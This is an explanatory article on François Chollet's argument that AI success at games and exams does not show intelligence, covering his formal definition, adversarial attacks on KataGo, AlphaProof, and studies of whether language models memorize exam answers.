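# François Chollet's argument that AI success at games and exams does not show intelligence

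## What do victories at chess, Go and video games show, according to Chollet?

François Chollet is an AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used program for building neural networks, and who worked at Google as a software engineer in 2019. That year he published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper arguing that a machine's success at a known task is little evidence of its intelligence, because its makers can achieve that success by means other than intelligence. He had in mind the field's most famous victories, at chess, Go and, most recently, the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. In 2023, after several language models had passed professional exams, he applied the same reasoning to these models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

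Chollet's argument depends on four terms that he uses more strictly than people do in everyday speech. *Skill* is how well a system performs at a given task. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning that task, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Intelligence* is how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skills, over a range of tasks that demand adaptation. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle tests Chollet introduced in the paper, shortens this on its *ARC-AGI Series* page to "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". For example, a language model's training starts with *pretraining*, a very large stage on general text, and whatever the model learns there counts as a prior when someone later gives it a new task.

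### From human skill to machine skill

Chollet argues that skill is reasonable evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, for example, and humans did not evolve to play it. A strong player must therefore have learned the game using general abilities, which they could have applied to many other things.

Engineers, however, can design a machine to play chess and do nothing else. The inference from skill to intelligence required a player who started from zero with general abilities, and the chess machine did not start that way. In a December 2019 interview with The Verge, *Why video games and board games aren't a good measure of AI*, Chollet said that general intelligence can produce particular skills but that "there is no path in reverse". In the paper, he writes, "High skill is not high intelligence." He allows one exception, a task that consists of acquiring new skills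 over a broad range of unfamiliar problems, which is the kind of task he wants researchers to measure.

The step is logically valid, but it does not establish Chollet's stronger claim in the interview that skill in machines is "entirely orthogonal" to intelligence. A skill is weaker evidence of intelligence when the shortcuts to it take less engineering or data. He also told The Verge that the data a network needs grows combinatorially with the complexity of the task. If so, some tasks should be too varied for any feasible amount of engineering or data to cover, and high skill at one of those would be hard to explain without some ability to generalize, that is, to handle situations that differ from those met before. The dispute is then partly about how much engineering and data the shortcuts took in each game, and how far the resulting programs generalized.

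### Buying skill with priors or with data

Developers can make a system skilled by building knowledge into it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined very fast search through possible moves with rules for judging positions. Engineers and chess masters had largely worked out those rules, so the understanding of chess was theirs. Chollet said in the interview that if chess is the measure of intelligence, the field ends up with tree search and minimax, the technique of looking ahead through moves and replies and choosing the move with the best worst case. Neither is useful for learning something new.

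Chollet argues that unlimited experience can also produce skill without intelligence, and he illustrates this with a deliberately crude program. For any game that a computer can simulate, the program generates an enormous number of situations and stores each one in a table with a move that works well in it. To play, it finds the stored situation nearest to the current one and copies its move. If the table is sparse, the nearest situation may be quite different from the current one, and the copied move will often be bad. With enough entries, the nearest situation is always close enough for its move to work, so the program can reach any desired standard of play. It cannot learn anything else, and a small change in the rules could make every entry worthless. Chollet claims that a large neural network trained on a dense sample of game situations gains its skill in much the same way, but with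 a better method of filling in between the sampled situations.

The example proves that unlimited data can produce skill without intelligence, but not that any actual program works like the table. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible states in Go at about 10<sup>172</sup>, far too many for a table to cover, so a program that plays Go well must be generalizing somehow. Chollet accepts this. He asks how far the generalization reaches, and sorts the possible answers into four levels.

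| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations that its makers have fully worked out | A tic-tac-toe program that runs through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, within one task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Situations that its makers did not foresee, across a wide family of related tasks | A car that drives itself anywhere, in any conditions |
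| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

Chollet placed the AI of 2019 at the local level. When a program handles an unfamiliar situation that its developers anticipated and prepared it for, he credits the developers. So he looks for *developer-aware generalization*, meaning success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before.

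### OpenAI Five

Chollet's main recent example was OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for winning and for useful events along the way, and adjusts itself to earn more of them. In training it played against current and older copies of itself.

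In the interview, Chollet complained that the program needed 45,000 years of play and handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. He also complained that within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

The first complaint is correct. OpenAI (2019) gave the same figure when it announced the victory. It added that the team had expected to need new algorithms but found that the fundamental improvement it needed was scale. (In the wider debate, *scaling* means improving models by adding data, computation and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.) The program chose an action 7.5 times a second, so 45,000 years of play amounts to roughly ten trillion decisions. Built-in knowledge also helped. In the project's technical account, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues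 (2019) explain that hand-written scripts chose the order in which characters bought items, and that team members who knew the game designed the rewards.

Chollet was off by one on the number of characters, which Berner and colleagues give as 17 out of 117. When the team tried to add more, several weeks of training with up to 25 characters brought the new ones to about the 95th percentile of human players, but not to professional level in time for the match. OpenAI thought the problem solvable. Still, the program was learning the extra characters through more training, as Chollet's account predicts. It did surprise its makers by generalizing in one respect. It had trained only beside copies of itself, yet it could play on a team with humans without further preparation.

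The third complaint is overstated. OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days, partly to find out whether anyone could exploit it. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and the program won 99.4 percent of them. Many of those wins came from opponents giving up partway, but without them the program still lost only about one game in a hundred. Twenty-nine teams won the 42 games that the program lost. ONE Esports identified the first team to win as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games and that only three others had won three in a row. At most a handful of teams could be said to have beaten the program "reliably". Four days may also have been too short for a winning strategy to spread, so the event is weak evidence either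 way.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Much better evidence of brittleness came three years later, when Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search uses the network to examine possible continuations. More search, measured in "visits" per move, makes KataGo stronger.

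The team trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team blocked that by hand and trained again. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

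This adversary won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, and 72 percent at ten million visits. Training it took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet it plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games, learned its strategy and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

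KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning. After further training it was back to 47 percent at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses more thoroughly:

- **More training on ring positions.** Against a KataGo version from December 2023, a new adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick. Another ring attack won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, at 65,536 visits.
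- **Nine rounds of attack and defense in turn.** The final KataGo resisted the earlier adversaries. A fresh one, trained with under 5 percent of its computation, won 81 percent at 512 visits, although only 4 percent at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its reading of the board from small neighborhoods, which might explain why large rings confuse it. The team trained a strong Go program on a transformer, a design without that restriction, and it lost 78 percent of games to a ring attack.

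Both teams were studying how reliable AI systems are under attack, not testing Chollet's thesis, but their results fit it well. To a human player, the different rings are nearly the same problem, and a novice can learn the defense from a short explanation. KataGo trained on many examples, yet what it learned about one ring did not carry over to the next. KataGo is far beyond any human at ordinary play, but here it showed only local generalization, and a narrow form even of that.

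A person would change tactics after a loss or two, which the frozen KataGo could not do. This difference is one answer to the objection that the contest was unfair because human players might also show odd blind spots if an opponent could practice for thousands of games against a frozen copy of them. The retraining experiments answer the objection more directly, because they gave the program a chance to learn.

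### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of game-playing AI have long complained about what the field calls the "AI effect". Critics say that a feat requires intelligence, but once a machine performs it, they decide that it never did. On this view, Chollet is only the latest critic to change the standard after a machine has met it.

Chollet answers that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. Writing a champion chess program took intelligence, but that intelligence belonged to the programmers, and the program is its product. The confusion does no harm with a human player, because the same mind learned the game and plays it. Deep Blue showed that people who had expected a chess champion to be a thinking machine were wrong about what chess required.

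This reply is fair because Chollet said in advance that success on new tasks, with known priors and limited experience, would change his mind. But it suits Deep Blue better than the Go programs. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned from human games and then from playing itself, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from self-play alone. Much of the process of acquiring skill therefore took place inside the machine, so in *On the Measure of Intelligence* Chollet has to judge these programs as learners as well as finished players.

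*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about reinforcement learning, cites AlphaGo's "Move 37" and similar cases as evidence that reward-driven programs can invent new knowledge and do more than interpolate between their training examples. AlphaGo played the move in its 2016 match, against centuries of accepted wisdom, and people have studied it since. The move is good evidence against the idea that AlphaGo merely replayed human games. Chollet, however, objects to how much play AlphaGo needed to learn and questions whether what it learned was useful for anything besides Go.

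### What carried over from Go

Chollet remarked in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. This soon stopped being true, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists descendants of AlphaZero that have been applied to quantum dynamics, sorting and matrix multiplication.

The matrix program, AlphaTensor, shows how the method can be applied to other problems. Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, takes many individual multiplications, and mathematicians want to use as few as possible. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for a shorter recipe into a one-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array that represents the multiplication problem. On each move the player subtracts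 a simple piece from the array and loses one point, and the player wins when only zeros remain. A win in *R* moves gives a correct recipe with *R* multiplications. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor found a recipe with 47 multiplications, while the previous best, from 1969, needed 49.

AlphaProof, the system that Hubert and colleagues describe, similarly treats proving a theorem as a game, in which the moves are steps of a formal proof and a proof checker tests whether they are valid. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, the level of a silver medal, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo signaled that the techniques were ready for real scientific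 problems.

AlphaTensor and AlphaProof reused the Go player's training method, in which a network guides a search and the results of the search train the network, but not the trained player itself. AlphaTensor needed a new network design, artificial practice problems and training from scratch. AlphaProof needed pretraining on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then examples from human proofs, then some 80 million formal problems that a language model had translated from about a million ordinary ones. In both cases people saw that the new problem could become a game and converted it themselves. Chollet's point about trained programs still holds, because developers still did most of the adapting.

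Chollet's broader verdict on such projects is less convincing. He told The Verge that unlimited skill at chosen tasks would not bring the field "one inch closer to general intelligence". But a learning method that still works when people move it from Go to algebra to proofs is general in a way that Deep Blue's chess knowledge never was.

AlphaProof can also adapt to a problem that its ordinary search fails to solve. It generates many simpler or more general variants of the problem and trains on them before returning to the original. On two sets of problems kept out of its training, this solved a further 15 percent of the problems, compared with a long search alone. Within formal mathematics, the system is acquiring skill at a problem it has not met before, which is close to what Chollet asked for. But this can take hundreds of processor-days for one problem, and by his definition, using that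 much computation counts against it.

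## How does Chollet define intelligence, and can it be measured?

AlphaProof, unlike Deep Blue, can learn during a test, so comparing them fairly requires a definition of intelligence that distinguishes a system's ability to learn from what it has already learned. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines intelligence as efficient skill acquisition and expresses it in a formula that also accounts for how much generalization each task requires.

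### Skill programs and the systems that produce them

In Chollet's set-up, a *task* presents situations, such as chess positions, then scores the responses and returns feedback. An *intelligent system* learns from the feedback and produces a *skill program*, which responds to the situations. For example, when developers train a neural network to play a game, the intelligent system is the procedure that builds and trains the network, and the skill program is the trained network.

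In each cycle of training, the system produces a skill program without seeing the next situation, the program responds to that situation, the task returns a score and feedback, and the system updates itself. When training ends, the system produces one last program. The evaluation tests this program on new situations, and the system can no longer change it. The program's skill is its average score over all the evaluations it could face.

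Chollet therefore attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it. By these definitions, the frozen KataGo that kept losing to a weak adversary was a skill program. When its developers trained it on ring positions, they were running the intelligent system again. Chollet warns that his evaluation phase differs from a child's school exam, because the child keeps learning during the exam. He would represent the exam as more training, without feedback.

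### Measuring knowledge by the length of programs

Chollet measures how much knowledge a system starts with using *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of symbols. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. The *relative* complexity of one string given another is the length of the shortest program that turns the second into the first. It is close to zero if the second string contains the first.

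Programs are strings too, so the same method can measure how much of a solution a system already has. Chollet takes the shortest program that would reach a chosen level of skill at the task. He treats this program as the solution and expresses three quantities as fractions of its complexity:

- **Priors (*P*)** are the part of the solution that the initial system already supplies. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and the initial system leaves only 200 bits to be added, *P* is 0.8. Irrelevant knowledge counts for almost nothing.
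- **Experience (*E*)** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up step by step. Each step counts for as much of the missing solution as a perfect learner could have filled in from that step's data.
- **Developer-aware generalization difficulty (*GD*)** is the part of the solution still missing after one combines the initial system with the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. The initial system contains whatever its developers built in, so their foresight lowers *GD*.

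(Chollet's text describes *GD* as the fraction that training "explained", but his formula gives the unexplained fraction, as his argument requires.)

An example from the paper shows why the shortest program that fits the training data may not be enough. A learner sees two labeled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for unfamiliar situations means keeping information that seemed useless during training. The successful program works like his lookup table for games, so his objection to the table must be more about the amount of data it needs than about its method.

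### The formula

Chollet calls one course of training a *curriculum*. For a single task and curriculum, the system's efficiency is *GD* divided by *P* + *E*, or how much generalization the task demanded relative to the information the system had. The full score is:

*I* = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub> · Σ<sub>C</sub> Pr(C) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here T is a task, C is a curriculum that brings the system up to the required skill, and Pr(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum gives the system's expected efficiency at the task. The formula multiplies this efficiency by the skill threshold θ and by ω, the value the evaluator places on solving the task, and averages the results over the tasks in the chosen range, or *scope*. Curricula that fail to produce enough skill add nothing to the sum, so a system that learns a task only half the time gets about half the credit.

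Priors lower the score by increasing the denominator and by limiting *GD*, which cannot be much larger than the part of the solution that the initial system lacks.

In this example with invented numbers, three systems reach the same skill at the same task. Each learns through a single curriculum that is certain to occur, and the task's value times its threshold is 1.

| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | Score |
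|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Efficient learner | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner with huge data | 0.05 | 9.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A test of skill would rank the three systems equal, but the efficient learner's intelligence score is ten times the hand-built system's and a hundred times the slow learner's. The other two both have a low *GD*, because the hand-built system's makers supplied nearly everything the test required and the slow learner's training covered nearly all of it. They are simplified, exaggerated versions of Deep Blue and OpenAI Five, whose real values nobody knows.

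The slow learner's *E* is far above 1 because the same information can count many times. Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long and the slow learner starts with 50 of them, so it lacks 950. If it retains only about a tenth of the relevant information in each step, the rest is still new to it the next time and counts again. By the time it has gained the missing 950 bits, it has received 9,950. For a fast learner on the same curriculum, the repeats add nothing to *E* because they contain nothing new to it. *P* and *GD* cannot exceed 1 because each is a fraction of one solution.

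Chollet's formula counts only information, so the hundreds of processor-days that AlphaProof can use on one problem do not lower its score. They would lower it only under the variants he suggests for special purposes, which add penalties for computation, time, energy or risk.

This omission matters because computation can substitute for information. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a program that searches for a secret string of bits by trying every possibility. With 20 bits it may need about a million attempts, and each revealed bit halves that number. Sunehag therefore fixes the amount of outside information and asks what a system can achieve with each amount of computation. He calls this the system's "grasp", and calls success through sheer computation "grind". According to Sunehag, Chollet's measure concerns the resources needed to acquire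 an ability, not those needed to use it.

### Legg and Hutter's definition

The best-known formal alternative is an older definition from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their environments are programs that send the agent observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. The agent's score is a weighted sum of its expected rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

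Deep Blue scores very low under both definitions, but for different reasons. Legg and Hutter give it a low score because it can only play chess, and they rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. Chollet would give it a low score even within chess, because its makers supplied the knowledge.

The two definitions disagree more sharply about an agent that starts with good strategies for a great many environments. It would score very high on Legg and Hutter's scale, which does not penalize priors or data, but close to zero on Chollet's, because it has almost nothing left to generalize to. Legg and Hutter's scale does reward fast learning indirectly, since a slow learner misses rewards while it learns.

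They also reject including efficiency in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to counting computation, but Chollet's formula does not do that. A closer analogy is two people who reach the same standard in a language, one after a month of lessons and the other after ten years. Many people would say the first showed more intelligence, or at least more talent for languages.

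### Why nobody can calculate the score

No one has calculated Chollet's score for a real AI system, because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest would mean ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell which of those run forever. The length of any working program is an upper limit on the complexity. But *P*, *E* and *GD* depend on differences and ratios between complexities, and upper limits on two numbers do not determine their difference or ratio.

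Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue between a computer scientist and a former student, raises the further problem that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but Chollet divides one complexity by another, so the constant can change the result. Gurevich imagines a task with a *GD* of 1/100 in one language, meaning that it requires almost no generalization. In a second language, where both complexities are a million bits larger, the same task has a *GD* of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1.

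The second language is contrived, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle settle on a language with little built-in information. The problem also shrinks when the solution is very long compared with the constant, so it is most serious for small puzzles with short solutions. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, similarly calls both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's "highly subjective", and notes that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal by Legg and Hutter's standard.

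Chollet proposes that researchers optimize "a computable approximation" of the formula rather than calculate it exactly, and admits that fully quantifying a system's priors would generally be impractical. In practice, he advises giving systems with similar priors the same tasks and seeing which reaches a set level of skill with the least experience. ARC-AGI is his attempt at a test of this kind.

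This advice is sensible, but it does not depend on the mathematics. Gurevich says that the paper proves no theorems and that its formalization is "not convincing", though algorithmic complexity may still be useful as inspiration. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, writes that the formalism "plays no operative role in the test", because people designed most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by human performance.

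Hernández-Orallo's own test puts part of the theory into practice. Models must continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is to go clockwise around the Mediterranean. An item's difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe the rule to a small language model, which serves as the reference machine, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens that model uses to carry out the rule. The result is an estimate because the search for the shortest description is approximate.

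Across twelve models, success fell as estimated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The test therefore gives a workable complexity-based scale of difficulty. But it measures how hard a problem a model can solve, without subtracting what the model already knew or dividing by the data it needed. A computable version of Chollet's ratio would also require both figures, which are the hardest to obtain for a large language model.

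### Which tasks count, and where does pretraining belong?

Even with unlimited computing power, the evaluator would have to choose the tasks and their values. If one system learns spatial puzzles efficiently and another learns languages efficiently, the choice of the value function ω determines which is more intelligent. Chollet accepts this and calls the value function a "subjective frame of reference". He argues that researchers can at present meaningfully assess intelligence only on tasks relevant to humans, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of any human standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that any narrow choice of tasks is risky, because a test built on one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles and little else.

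Chollet's set-up does not settle whether a language model's pretraining counts as prior knowledge or as experience. He assumes for simplicity that a system starts each task blank, apart from built-in priors, and says that the definitions could be extended to lifelong learning. If the intelligent system is the trained model, what it gained from pretraining is a prior, much like the innate knowledge that evolution gave humans, but if the system is the training procedure, the pretraining text is experience.

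The choice can change the score greatly, because *P* cannot exceed 1 but *E* can. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pretraining gives a model 60 percent of the solution to a new task and a few examples supply the other 40 percent. If pretraining counts as priors, *P* + *E* is 1. If it counts as experience, and the model had to receive the relevant information ten times to absorb it, *P* + *E* is 6.4. With *GD* held at 0.3 for simplicity, the score falls from 0.3 to about 0.05, although the model and its behavior are the same.

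### Why efficiency and not ability?

Several writers accept that efficiency matters but deny that it is the same thing as intelligence. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, calls a language model with fixed parameters intelligent within a domain if it reliably solves problems there, even though it cannot learn. Ng treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, writes that a trained system that has stopped learning has zero current efficiency at acquiring knowledge, "not zero intelligence". Chollet can reply that such a system is a skill program, and that any intelligence lies in the process that produced it. But this only repeats his definition, which someone who uses the word differently has no reason to accept.

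Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults, so a definition based on learning efficiency implies that human intelligence declines with age. Chollet's formula only partly avoids this result. Learners get no credit for tasks at which they cannot reach the required skill, but an adult's knowledge counts as priors, which lowers the adult's score. Chen also points out that one student may learn faster at first and another faster near the end. Chollet handles this by fixing the level of skill before comparing learners, but the ranking can then depend on the level chosen.

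Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research, not as the "one true" definition, and says that many definitions may be valid in different contexts. That is a reasonable defense, but his formula separates skill from intelligence by construction, so it cannot be evidence that people who equate the two are mistaken. Gurevich accepts efficient skill acquisition as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. He also quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asks what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

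The best answer to Valiant is that efficiency should predict how well a system will handle tasks it was not prepared for, while attained ability describes what it can already do. This is an empirical claim, and Chollet himself says that a good benchmark should show how well its scores predict success at real tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) doubt that intelligence tests predict such success, and would rather measure how broadly and reliably a model performs. They found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. However, preferences among answers to everyday requests are weak evidence of how well a model learns an unfamiliar task, so this result leaves Chollet's claim largely untested.

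## Do language models pass professional exams by memorizing?

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and its results on more than 30 exams and contests written for people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 298 out of 400, or about the 90th percentile, on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many US states take to qualify as lawyers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 10th percentile. GPT-4 also reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate schools, and answered 77 percent of the theory questions for advanced sommeliers correctly. It did badly on a few tests, including programming contests from the website Codeforces, where it was below the 5th percentile.

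OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for these exams. Nearly all of the model's ability to answer the questions came from pretraining. On the multiple-choice questions, it averaged 73.7 percent after pretraining alone and 74.0 percent after further training on human feedback.

### How good was the bar exam score?

The organization that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles, so GPT-4's rank depends on which test-takers it is compared with. OpenAI gave no source for its percentile figure. Martínez (2023), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that the figure matched charts from February sittings of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and scores are much lower, with a median of about 264 in February compared with 282 in July.

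Martínez kept the score of 298 and compared it with other groups. For first-time takers and those who passed, he had to estimate the spread of scores from published averages and pass rates, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
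| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half kept its overall result up. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which restates the corrected figures, puts that score at the 86th percentile of July test-takers. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay score because of problems with the grading.

His correction shows that GPT-4 was less skilled than OpenAI suggested, but Chollet's objection that such skill does not show intelligence applies to a score at the 48th percentile as much as to one at the 90th.

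### Chollet's posts of 2023

On March 21, a week after the release, Chollet wrote on Twitter that a system's skill at any task, "even a very large collection of tasks", has "absolutely no connection" to its intelligence. He added that the only way to measure intelligence is to give the system tasks it was not prepared for.

This claim is stronger than his own definition supports. Skill is one factor in his 2019 formula, so if two systems have the same priors and training and only one learns the task, that one scores higher. Skill is therefore informative when the priors and training are known. Outsiders could not judge GPT-4's skill this way because OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its training data. ARC Prize's current wording, that task-specific skill "is not a good proxy" for intelligence, is milder and easier to defend.

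In December 2023 Chollet complained that too few people understood the difference between memorization and understanding. He described it as a practical difference in behavior, namely whether a system is capable of broad generalization, and said that it did not depend on lofty questions about internal models of the world. This makes the charge of memorization testable, but people who make it about exams may mean different things:

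- The model recalls the answers to the exam's questions.
- The model recalls methods of solution and applies them to new questions.
- The model has learned what the exam asks but lacks the professional skills that a pass indicates in a person.

### Did the models recall the answers?

OpenAI checked for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. It removed spaces and symbols from the text, took three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searched the training data for them. It found no matches for the bar exam, but found matches for 39 percent of questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and for 73 percent on a high-school exam in US history. It then estimated each score without the matching questions. Most scores barely changed, and the LSAT score rose from 163 to 169. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

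The check was weak. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that it would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in wording could hide a match.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reported strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorized programming problems. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, had found that GPT-4 solved ten of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested it on easy problems from different parts of that year, it regularly solved those from before September 5 and none from after September 12. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 could also link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

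Such a sharp break is hard to explain without recall. However, recall did not inflate OpenAI's published Codeforces result, because OpenAI used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that the bar exam, unlike most of the other exams, was probably new, though outsiders cannot verify that GPT-4 had never seen its questions.

Exams that became public after a model's training data ended are a better test of whether it is memorizing. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam and bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam, although its training data ended before the exam became public. Caplan admitted he was wrong, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *On overexcitable children* (2023).

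That was a single exam, but a much larger test of newer models suggests the same conclusion. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025. The Japanese government released the 2025 questions and answers in April 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The researchers switched off internet search for three of the models and instructed the fourth, Grok-4, not to use it.

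| Model | 2019 exam (393 questions) | 2025 exam (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4 | 95.2% | 96.0% |

None of the models did significantly worse on the exam it could not have seen. Even on the hardest questions of 2025, which fewer than 70 percent of medical students had answered correctly, they scored between 90 and 95 percent. This is the opposite of He's result with GPT-4 on Codeforces. Recalling answers may have helped models in 2023, but these models did not need to do so to pass a medical exam.

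The 2023 scores are also out of date as a measure of skill. Liu and colleagues cite a review in which GPT-4 averaged about 81 percent on national medical licensing exams. *Reasoning-optimised large language models reach near-expert accuracy on board-style orthopaedic exams* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 69.7 percent of 702 questions in the style of exams for orthopedic surgeons, while OpenAI's later model o3 correctly answered 93.6 percent. The best models now have little room to improve on exams of this kind.

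### Did they recall methods?

A new exam contains familiar kinds of question, so a model may still pass it by recalling methods, which is the kind of memorization Chollet mainly has in mind. In another post, he argued that language models mostly store and retrieve "program templates". His example is the equation *ax* + *b* = *c*. Someone who has memorized the procedure for finding *x* can use it with any numbers, but Chollet still regards this as memorization, of a higher order. The alternative is to work out the procedure knowing only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide. He held that language models could not do this on their own, though they could be part of a larger system that searches for new programs.

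Human professionals also rely on learned methods and get credit for it on exams. It is more revealing to test whether a model detects when the usual method no longer works, and several studies have tried to do this by altering exam questions.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions in the style of medical licensing exams and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93 to 84 percent and o3-mini from 96 to 79, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81 to 43.

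Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. But the altered questions require more knowledge. A test-taker has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, rather than just see that one option is better than the others. Good doctors might lose points as well, but the team did not test any. The results therefore show that the models were less reliable than their original scores suggested, but not how much of the loss came from pattern matching.

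A much larger study has a similar weakness. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) altered about 26,000 questions and tested 21 models, none of them a flagship commercial system. For some questions, the models had to list the true statements themselves instead of choosing from combinations such as "statements 1, 3 and 4 are true". In others, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the answers is correct". The best model's score, that of Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77 to 47 percent.

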